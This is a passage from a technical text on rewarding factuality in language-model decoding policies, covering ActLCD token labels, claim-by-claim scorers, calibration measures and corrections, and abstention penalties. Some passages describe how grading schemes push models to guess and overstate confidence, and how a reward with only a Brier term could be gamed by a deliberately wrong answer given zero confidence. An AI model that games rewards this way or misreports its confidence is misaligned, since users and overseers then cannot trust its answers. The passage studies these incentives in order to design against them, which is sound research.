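A composite score is still useful for training. It takes very little computation, and its continuous scale can distinguish two imperfect summaries that a pass-or-fail check would treat alike. It suits goals such as length and repetition, which a program can measure directly, but training for truthfulness requires a signal that depends on the content of the text.

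### Labelling tokens for ActLCD

ActLCD switches layer contrasting on or off at each token, so Zhang and colleagues built a label for each token in three steps.

The researchers first had the model write answers while a program logged its five most probable candidates at each of several layers, along with their probabilities. They then gave the wrong answers to GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and asked it to return only the wrong part of each. In the example they gave GPT-4o, the question is why veins appear blue, the wrong answer is that they contain deoxygenated blood, and the part to return is "deoxygenated blood". Finally, a matching program searched the log for the returned words and labelled the corresponding tokens. Because a word can be several tokens long, the program followed partial matches from one token to the next and labelled the tokens only when the whole span matched.

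The prompts give GPT-4o different amounts of reference information depending on the dataset. The prompt for TruthfulQA lists typical correct answers, and the one for StrategyQA gives the correct answer and supporting facts. For mathematics problems, the prompt gives only the correct final answer, so GPT-4o has to find the error in the working on its own. For LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers, the printed prompt contains only the question and the wrong answer.

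The example in the StrategyQA prompt also shows that a marked span can match an error only loosely. In it, a wrong answer states that shrimp scampi contains no shrimp. The span covers that claim and the next sentence, which lists ingredients the dish does contain, such as garlic and butter, but it omits two later sentences that repeat the claim. Omitting them may be reasonable if the aim is to find where the error began, but the labelling program then treats the repeated falsehoods as acceptable tokens.

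Matching can introduce further errors. If the program can't find a span, for example because GPT-4o changed a word, it discards the span, and the false tokens stay labelled as acceptable. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid labelling true tokens as false. The program also searches from the start of the text and uses each span once. If a model writes "Sydney is the largest city, and the capital is Sydney" and GPT-4o returns "Sydney", the program would match the first "Sydney", which is true, instead of the false second one. As written, the preprint's pseudocode never finishes matching a one-token span, though the actual code may handle this.

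The preprint's text and pseudocode define the labels in opposite ways. The text gives hallucinated tokens a 1 and all others a 0, while the pseudocode starts every token at 1 and changes those in a matched false span to 0. In ActLCD's first training stage, the policy learns to imitate these labels as actions, with 1 meaning that contrasting is on. It therefore learns to contrast at false tokens under the text's labels but everywhere else under the pseudocode's, unless another part of the program reverses them. Zhang and colleagues later published the paper at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, so anyone reusing the method should check the labels against the published version and the code before training.

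### What a span label leaves open

Even a perfectly placed label shows only that a token belongs to a false span. It doesn't show whether contrasting would have corrected that token, because GPT-4o judged only the existing answer, not one generated with contrasting.

In the earlier example, contrasting replaced "Sydney" with "Canberra", but it could not have done so if "Canberra" had fallen below the cut-off. Greedy decoding would produce "Sydney" either way, and GPT-4o would mark the same word. The reward therefore encourages the policy to turn contrasting on in both cases, although contrasting helps only when "Canberra" passes the cut-off.

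The later tokens of a false span have a related problem. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Sydney" into "Syd" and "ney". After "Syd", the sensible next token is "ney", and replacing it would probably produce nonsense. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) gives some evidence that the first token differs from the later ones. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with hallucinations marked token by token, the first token of a hallucinated span tends to have higher entropy than those after it, a difference that is lost when the whole span gets the same label.

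The best place to act may even be before the marked span. In the answer about veins, the marked words are "deoxygenated blood", but the model has already written "because they contain", which leads towards an explanation based on what is in the veins. The correct explanation, which is about how light passes through tissue, would need a different sentence.

A direct test would generate two continuations from the same partial answer, one with contrasting applied at the next token and one without, and score both. Testing every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,000 continuations, so a designer could test only a sample of tokens. The ActLCD logs allow a partial check that requires less computation. When a candidate appears in the top five at both the early and the late layer, the log contains enough to compute its ratio. A program could then often work out whether contrasting would have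 changed the token, though someone would still have to judge whether the new token was true.

### From a reward table to a threshold

Zhang and colleagues turn the labels into rewards by comparing each action with the label:

| Action | Token needs contrasting | Token does not need contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting on | +1 | −1 |
| Contrasting off | −5 | +2 |

The largest number is the penalty for leaving contrasting off at a token that needs it. Zhang and colleagues chose this because their main aim was to reduce hallucination. They gave a reward of 2 for correctly leaving it off, to save computation and avoid changing tokens that were already right.

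Let $p$ be the probability that the current token needs contrasting. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, the expected rewards are

$$\text{on: } p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

$$\text{off: } -5p+2(1-p)=2-7p$$

Turning contrasting on is better when $2p-1>2-7p$, or $p>1/3$. Under a symmetric table, with +1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, the threshold would be 1/2.

The threshold depends on two differences in reward. At a token that needs contrasting, the correct choice earns 6 more than the wrong one, since $1-(-5)=6$. At a token that doesn't, the difference is 3, so the threshold is $3/(3+6)=1/3$. If correctly leaving contrasting off earned 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to $2/(2+6)=1/4$, so the extra reward makes the policy contrast somewhat less often. The rule also assumes that the policy's estimate of $p$ is calibrated.

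Zhang and colleagues tuned the four values by experiment and report the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of activations that were needed, and recall is the share of needed activations that the policy made. The values they chose gave 71.44% precision and 90.57% recall. The default values, which they don't list, gave 69.36% precision and 60.99% recall.

Converted to counts, these percentages mean that for every 100 tokens that needed contrasting, the chosen table led to 91 correct activations, 9 misses and 36 needless activations. The default table led to 61 correct activations, 39 misses and 27 needless activations. The chosen table therefore produced about 46 errors, against 66 for the default.

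A lower threshold alone doesn't explain this improvement. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest total errors. Lowering it to 1/3 would prevent some misses but add at least as many needless activations. Perhaps the default table was asymmetric, the probabilities were inaccurate, or the new rewards changed what the classifier learned.

There is also some doubt about what the percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe the chosen table's result as a strong tendency to identify non-hallucinated tokens correctly, which would fit the pseudocode, where 1 means that a token is not hallucinated. If those tokens are the positive cases, the result is much less impressive, because a program that labelled every token non-hallucinated would have a recall of 100%. Its precision would equal the share of non-hallucinated tokens, which could easily exceed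 71%.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Token labels require someone to collect and annotate answers before training, whereas a claim-by-claim scorer can judge new answers as the policy produces them. The best-known examples are FActScore and VeriScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure most such scorers share. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a search tool retrieves documents about each one, and a language model judges whether the documents support it. The factual precision of the answer is the number of supported claims divided by the total.

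Suppose a policy produces an answer about Canberra and the scorer extracts ten claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Supported |
| It lies inland | Supported |
| It lies between Sydney and Melbourne | Supported |
| Walter Burley Griffin helped design it | Supported |
| Marion Mahony Griffin helped design it | Supported |
| The winning design dates from a 1912 competition | Supported |
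| Parliament moved there in 1927 | Supported |
| The city dates from 1923 | Contradicted |
| It is the largest city in Australia | Contradicted |
| Griffin first sketched it on a train | No evidence found |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so the precision is 0.7, counting the claim about the train as wrong. Leaving that claim out would give 7/9, or 0.78. Counting such claims as wrong penalises the policy for stating obscure facts, but leaving them out gives it no reason to avoid inventions that no document mentions.

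Precision also depends on how finely the scorer splits the text. A prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for LongFact splits one sentence about an actor's breakthrough into five claims, including that *Memories of Murder* is a film. If the sentence were wrong only about the actor having the leading role, it would score 0.8 under that split, but 0 if the scorer treated it as a single claim.

Plain precision, used as a reward, favours short answers because adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. If 7 of an answer's 10 claims are correct, an extra claim has to be more than 70% likely to be true. If every claim so far is correct, an extra one can't raise the score and may lower it.

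Chen and colleagues add terms for detail and relevance. If $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total, their reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer that breaks the required format gets −1 instead.

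The weight λ determines how much accuracy the policy can give up for extra detail. For example, the Canberra answer has 10 claims, 7 of them supported, while a shorter answer might have 3 claims, all supported. Without the relevance term, and using natural logarithms, the long answer scores 0.84 and the short one 0.89 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the long answer scores higher, with 1.05 against 1.03. The two tie at a λ of about 0.16. The right value depends on how many errors a user would accept in exchange for a fuller answer.

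Scoring an answer's factuality takes much longer than checking a sum. Chen and colleagues report that the original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, which they cut to under five seconds by running searches in parallel and sending many claims at once to a pool of 70-billion-parameter language models. Scoring 10,000 training answers one after another would take about two weeks at two minutes each, or about 14 hours at five seconds each. The faster version makes training practical, but it still needs the pool of models and a search service.

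### Judging each sentence against evidence

A claim-by-claim scorer gives each claim its own verdict, but averaging the verdicts into one number hides which part of the answer was wrong. Li and Ng's Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), from May 2025, keeps some of that information. Each question comes with relevant evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. A program splits the model's reasoning into sentences, and a language model compares each one with the evidence. A sentence gets +1 if it follows from the evidence, −1 if it contradicts the evidence, and 0 if it does neither. The 0 covers expressions such as "Wait", which make no factual claim.

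If $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the sentences and $A$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

$$A+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(z_j)$$

where $R(z_j)$ is the score of sentence $j$. Suppose an answer has five sentences, three that follow from the evidence, one neutral and one that contradicts it. The average is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, so the reward is 1.4 with a correct final answer and 0.4 with a wrong one. Two wrong answers can now receive different rewards, which a plain final-answer check would not allow.

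Both parts count equally, so an answer with five supported sentences and a wrong conclusion scores 1, the same as an answer with the right conclusion and five neutral sentences. A designer who cares more about the conclusion would have to give it more weight.

FSPO also uses the sentence scores during the update. It samples several answers to a question and gives each one an advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if below. Normally, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. FSPO reverses the sign for tokens in a contradicted sentence when the answer's advantage is positive, and for tokens in a supported sentence when it is negative. If an answer's advantage is 0.8, for example, the tokens in its contradicted sentence get −0.8, so training makes them less likely.

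Li and Ng used this method to change the weights of language models. The same signal could also train a decoding policy, with each sentence's score applied to the decoding choices in that sentence. In a 500-token answer with 20 sentences of equal length, each score would cover 25 choices instead of all 500. The score still would not show which choice caused an error, and the cause might lie in an earlier sentence.

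The evidence limits what the score can detect. If the attached passages don't mention when Canberra was founded, a false date is neutral and doesn't directly lower the score. A true statement on a subject outside the passages is also neutral, so it doesn't raise the score. The method suits questions with good reference material better than open-ended requests.

### Rewards without retrieval during training

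Searching for evidence on every new answer uses a lot of resources, and much of the work is repeated because a model tends to make similar claims each time it answers the same question. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the searching to a preparation stage, so their system, KLCF, needs no search during training.

Preparation starts by sampling eight answers to each question from the original model at a high temperature. A program extracts the claims from all eight, retrieves ten documents for each claim from a local copy of Wikipedia, and uses a verifier model to sort the claims into supported, refuted and undecided. After removing duplicates and unimportant facts, the program turns the supported claims into a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which later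 scores new claims between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

During training, KLCF compares each new answer with the checklist and counts how many items the answer states correctly ($C$), contradicts ($D$) or leaves out ($M$). The two checklist rewards are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{C}{C+D+M},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{C}{C+D}$$

The truthfulness reward is the average score of all the claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. Suppose the checklist for Canberra has eight facts, and an answer states five of them correctly, contradicts one and leaves out two. The answer's recall is 5/8 = 0.63 and its precision is 5/6 = 0.83. Li and colleagues preferred weights of 1/4 for recall, 1/4 for precision and 1/2 for truthfulness. If the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average score of 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.76. The full reward adds smaller terms for general quality,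 length and format.

The checklist rewards the policy for including facts, while the truthfulness model discourages false ones. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the truthfulness reward alone. On LongWiki, a set of questions with long answers, the model's precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. This training changed the model's weights, and a decoding policy with a few settings would probably change both figures less.

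The savings are large. Li and colleagues compared the cost of three rewards, averaged over 50 samples:

| Reward | Seconds, run in sequence | Seconds, run in parallel | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 | 10.6 | 52 | About 56,000 |
| VeriScore | 235 | 10.9 | 33 | About 335,000 |
| KLCF | 57 | 2.0 | 0 | About 1,500 |

In a full training step, computing the KLCF reward took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The preparation for KLCF took 20 hours, so at 929 seconds saved per step, a run recovers that time after about 78 steps. Later training runs can reuse the same checklists, but a short run on new questions may save no time overall.

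The checklist contains only facts that turned up in the samples. A true fact that appears in 10% of the model's answers has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight independent answers, and one that appears in 5% has a 34% chance. If a policy brings out a fact missing from the samples, the checklist gives it no credit. This is less of a problem when the weights are frozen, because the policy controls the same model that produced the samples. But changing the decoding can still make rare facts more common, and the reward for any that aren't on the checklist depends entirely on the truthfulness model.

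The truthfulness model learned from claims that the original model had made and that had been checked against Wikipedia. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using a model's own knowledge as a standard could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia check to correct for this, but the check covers only the claims in the preparation data. For a new claim, the truthfulness model has to generalise from similar ones, and its score is useful as a reward only to the extent that higher-scoring claims are more often true.

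## Checking that the factuality score is calibrated

A decoding policy that weighs a possible error against a possible gain needs a calibrated score, one whose probabilities match how often claims are true. To check calibration, a designer needs to take a sample of scored claims and determine whether each is true using a method more reliable than the scorer, such as human review or a slower search.

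### A reliability table for twenty claims

Suppose a person checks twenty claims to which a scorer gave only three different scores:

| Score | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A reliability table compares each score with the share of claims at that score that are true. Scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers usually split the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of true claims in that bin.

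Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ claims, with average score $c_m$ and share true $a_m$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m-c_m|$$

For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ of each claim and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

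$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2$$

A claim scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The sum for the twenty claims is 5.10, so the Brier score is 5.10/20 = 0.255. Lower is better for both measures.

ECE can be misleading on its own. Twelve of the twenty claims are true, so a scorer that gave every claim 0.6 would have an ECE of 0, even though it couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to choose between methods. The constant scorer has a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the original scorer's 0.255. Replacing the three original scores with the observed shares of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 would lower the original scorer's Brier score to 0.225. The original scores therefore contain useful information, but their miscalibration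 raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it.

Both measures also depend on which items they include. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) notes that the usual ECE covers only the code snippets a detector flags for invented package names, so it ignores missed errors. The paper therefore adds a Brier score over all snippets and counts every unflagged one as having a hallucination probability of 0.

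Twenty claims are far too few to check calibration reliably. In a bin of five claims, changing one verdict changes the share of true claims by 0.2. In a bin of 100 claims that are true 80% of the time, the standard error is 0.04, so the observed share will usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88. Ten bins of that size require 1,000 labelled claims.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the twenty claims it is 0.63. Replacing the scores with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the ECE from 0.15 to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.63, because the order stays the same.

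*HalluScan* (2026) compared hallucination detectors. One method, based on self-consistency, compares several answers to the same question. It had the second-best AUROC of six methods, at 0.638, but an ECE of 0.372. When it estimated the probability of hallucination at between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual rate was between 39% and 69%. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, but came fourth on AUROC.

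The word "calibration" can also cause confusion. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses "relative calibration" to mean a ranking property and trains for it with a version of AUROC.

### What a wrong probability costs

Under ActLCD's reward table, turning layer contrasting on is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that a token needs it is above 1/3. Suppose the classifier gives a group of tokens a probability of 0.25, but 45% of them need contrasting. The policy stays inactive, although its expected rewards per token are

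$$\text{off: } 2-7(0.45)=-1.15$$

$$\text{on: } 2(0.45)-1=-0.10$$

The mistake reduces the expected reward by 1.05 per token. If the classifier had given the same tokens a probability of 0.35, that would still have been too low, but the policy would have made the right choice. In general, an error reduces the expected reward by $9\,|p-1/3|$ per token when the classifier's probability and the true probability $p$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and has no effect otherwise.

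This makes overall ECE a poor guide to how much reward is lost. If 40 tokens in a 500-token answer have this error, they add only 0.016 to the ECE but reduce the reward by 42 points. By contrast, a classifier that gave 0.6 to every token when the true frequency was 0.8 would have an ECE of 0.20 but cause no loss of reward. A designer should therefore check the bins near the threshold most closely.

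Zhang and colleagues report no calibration measure for ActLCD's classifier, so the preprint doesn't show how often it makes such errors. Their final policy compares learned estimates of future reward instead of testing a probability against 1/3, but estimates that understate the benefit of contrasting would have the same effect.

When the score is the reward, some errors are harmless. Adding 0.1 to the score of every answer changes nothing if training compares each answer with the average for its prompt. Errors that vary with the type of claim are more dangerous, and a reliability table that pools all claims can fail to show them. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to 40 geography claims, of which 38 are true, and to 40 biographical claims, of which 26 are true. The scorer looks calibrated overall because 64 of the 80 claims (80%) are true, but both types earn the same reward even though 95% of the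 geography claims are true and only 65% of the biographical ones.

The remedy is a separate table for each type. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this for hallucination scores for the open model Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. It measures the calibration error within each topic and reports the worst as well as the average. Small groups need extra labels, so a designer has to decide in advance which differences matter.

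### Published measurements

Detectors trained for a particular kind of question can be quite well calibrated. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.02 to 0.04 for detectors that read the internal activations of four language models, three of them medical. *KG-Guard* (2026), which checks answers taken from a knowledge base, had ECEs of 0.023, 0.045 and 0.084 on three datasets without later correction.

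Calibration results are worse for long answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared scorers for individual claims and sentences, using FActScore verdicts as labels. Most claim scorers were at best moderately calibrated and rarely had an ECE below 0.1, and sentence scorers tended to do worse. Because the labels come from FActScore, a scorer calibrated against them also reflects any mistakes FActScore makes.

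The calibration of reward models varies just as much. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a general 32-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.27 when judging responses as bad, normal or good. Two versions trained as reward models had ECEs of 0.11 and 0.05. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 after a correction, but its task was to predict which of two responses is better. A reward model can be well calibrated on such pairs even if its score for a single answer isn't the probability that the answer is true. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes each pair in both orders, reversing the label when it swaps the responses, so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first.

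These figures come from different tasks and labels, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that an ECE below 0.05 is achievable on familiar data but not guaranteed.

### Correcting the scores

A designer can often correct the probabilities without retraining the scorer. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be surprisingly effective for neural networks, often more so than complicated alternatives. It is the same operation as changing the temperature in decoding, but applied to the scorer. The program converts a score $s$ to a logit, divides it by a positive number $T$ and converts it back:

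$$s'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

Scores move towards 0.5 when $T$ is above 1 and away from it when $T$ is below 1. The program chooses the $T$ that makes the observed labels most probable. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the same method as minimising the negative log-likelihood. For the twenty claims, the best $T$ is about 2.6. It turns 0.9 into 0.70, 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.2 into 0.37, and reduces the ECE from 0.15 to about 0.02. This overstates the improvement because the same claims are used for fitting and testing.

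Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves one across 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it therefore can't reduce accuracy when a classifier picks the more probable class. But ActLCD's threshold is 1/3, so temperature scaling can change its decisions. With a $T$ of 2, for instance, a probability of 0.25 becomes 0.37, which is above the threshold, and contrasting switches on.

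If the classifier gives a score of 0.25 to tokens that need contrasting 60% of the time, no value of $T$ can correct the score. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset $b$ and replaces $1/T$ with a fitted number $a$, so that $s'=\sigma(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b)$. A positive offset raises all the scores.

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the correction except that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the labelled claims by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever their shares true are in the wrong order. Suppose there are 100 claims at each of four scores:

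| Score | Share true | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the program merges them and gives both their combined share of 0.5. A reward based on the corrected scores therefore no longer distinguishes the two groups. Because the method is flexible, it also mostly fits chance variation when the sample is small. For the original twenty claims, it would return the observed shares exactly and reach an ECE of 0, but the ECE would probably be higher on the next twenty.

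The number of labels should suit the calibration method. Agnihotri and Kapoor's scorer reached its best quality with about 100 labels when they used Platt scaling, which fits two parameters. A common rule of thumb for isotonic regression is at least 1,000 labels. With either method, the designer should test the correction on claims from different questions, because claims from one answer often share an error.

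### Text the policy has selected

Training a policy changes the text being scored, which can make the score miscalibrated even if the scorer stays the same. Suppose that, in ordinary text, 100 claims score 0.9, and 90 of them are true. Eighty are plain statements, of which 76 are true, and 20 contain exact dates, of which 14 are true. During training, the policy learns settings that produce more claims with exact dates, which score 0.9 more often than the vaguer statements they replace. Now, of every 100 claims that score 0.9, 20 are plain statements and 80 contain exact dates. If each type is as reliable as before, only 75 of the 100 are true.

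If a factuality score were calibrated separately for every prompt, picking the higher-scoring of two independent answers would leave it calibrated, because the choice would depend only on the scores. But designers normally check calibration on average over many prompts and types of text, and training can change the mix of prompts and text types at each score. Training also tends to push text towards high scores, where the original sample may have had few labels. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses calibration among the top-scoring candidates as a warning sign when a program selects from many samples.

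Calibration can also worsen when the generator or subject changes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed, consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. Recalibrating the reward models largely removed this bias. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Its expected calibration error was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on, but averaged 0.24 on six other datasets.

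Agnihotri and Kapoor, of FuturixAI, measured calibration during training. They fitted Platt scaling to their own 26-billion-parameter judge using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used the judge to reward a small language model for correct mathematics. On 25,600 answers from the model in training, the judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. A judge built on the same underlying model and corrected with the same labels, but with scores taken from its ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. The gap between reward and truth stayed stable over 100 training steps, so a single correction can last for a short run.

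The judge's calibration did not transfer to harder problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, and the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time. Training on this reward still improved the model. It scored 74.1% on a standard test, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance. Both runs trained the model's weights, not a decoding policy.

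The safest procedure is to repeat the check on the policy's own output:

1. Pause training and generate new answers with the current policy.
2. Sample claims across the range of scores, with extra claims near any threshold and at the top.
3. Label them without looking at the scores.
4. Build a new reliability table and refit the correction if the gaps have grown.
5. Test the new correction on separate questions before training resumes.

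Labelling 500 claims at two minutes each takes a person about 17 hours. A designer can reuse old labels by weighting each example by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the old policy. An answer that has become twice as likely gets twice the weight. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained a reward model with such weights after every few policy updates and got better results than with a fixed reward model. Weighting can't account for answers that the old policy could never produce. This is a serious problem with greedy decoding, because each policy gives only one answer to a prompt.

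Refitting also can't fix a scorer that ranks claims badly. If dated and plain claims get the same score, any correction based on the score alone gives them the same probability. The designer then has to add an input that separates them, or retrain the scorer.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The reward can also encourage a system to act on its own uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p-L(1-p)$. Setting the penalty to $L=t/(1-t)$ gives

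$$p-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-p)=\frac{p(1-t)-t(1-p)}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only above confidence $t$. For a model that is 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the expected rewards are:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
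| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating this penalty in the question. (Their preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) They argue that ordinary grading encourages hallucination because it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a hallucination.

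In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A decoding policy that relies on a frozen model's entropy may therefore be using a distorted measure of uncertainty, depending on how the model was trained.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later journal version, tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but they were still too confident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative total scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

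The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so ranking models by accuracy would discourage its use. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining has no benefit, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

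The same formula can set the reward for each claim in a long answer. If a true claim adds 1 to the reward and a false one subtracts $t/(1-t)$, including a claim raises the expected reward only when its probability of being true is above $t$. If the reward is instead factual precision, the fraction of claims that are true, this threshold depends on the rest of the answer.

The factuality reward works only if the verdicts are reliable or the scores are calibrated. When a program uses a claim's score $s$ in place of a verdict, the reward is $(s-t)/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a claim scored 0.9 earns 0.6. If only 70% of such claims are true, their average reward should be −0.2, so the reward encourages claims that it should discourage.

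### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A penalty for wrong answers requires the designer to choose a threshold. Damani and colleagues instead had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and rewarded both. If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

$$A-(q-A)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

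The second term is zero when $q=p$, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence is the true one. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues also show that a logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier term, although it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would get 0.

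The penalty must also be a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference $|q-A|$ instead of its square. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.48 for a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a confidence of 1. The absolute penalty therefore rewards overconfidence whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

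Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the passages to create uncertainty. Training on correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Adding the Brier term lowered the ECE to 0.03 and the accuracy to 62.1%. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21 with the Brier term, 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. An average gap of 0.21 is still too large for the model's confidence to serve as a reliable probability.

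Part of the gain came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. Without that step, the trained model's ECE on the original task was 0.09, and its answers averaged 113 tokens instead of 249. The same reasoning lowered the ECE of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The formula shows that accuracy and calibration agree at the best possible answer, but they can still conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the updates for the two goals can point in opposite directions and proposes training for each separately. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when confidence comes from agreement among sampled answers. If only one answer is correct and it disagrees with the others, a calibration reward alone makes that answer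 less likely. Adding a reward for correctness counters this.

A frozen model can't learn to state better confidences. A decoding policy could have a second output for confidence, trained with the same Brier term on the finished answers, but none of the policies described so far has one. That output would need the same checks as any other score, because the policy's choice of settings would keep changing the answers it scores.

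## Training the policy

With a set of actions and a checked reward, a designer can train the policy by adjusting its weights so that it picks better actions more often. Offline training uses a fixed store of texts. On-policy training generates new texts with the current policy and uses their rewards to update it. Zhang and colleagues trained ActLCD offline, while Su and colleagues trained on-policy, as did Bhardwaj and colleagues. Offline training takes much less computation because the language model doesn't have to write a new answer for every update. But stored texts show only the results of the decoding choices that produced them.

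### Offline training in two stages

ActLCD's training uses the same labelled tokens twice. In the first stage, called behaviour cloning, a network learns to imitate the labels. If $\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to the labelled action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

A labelled action with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61.

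The second stage trains a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. At each token, training moves $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

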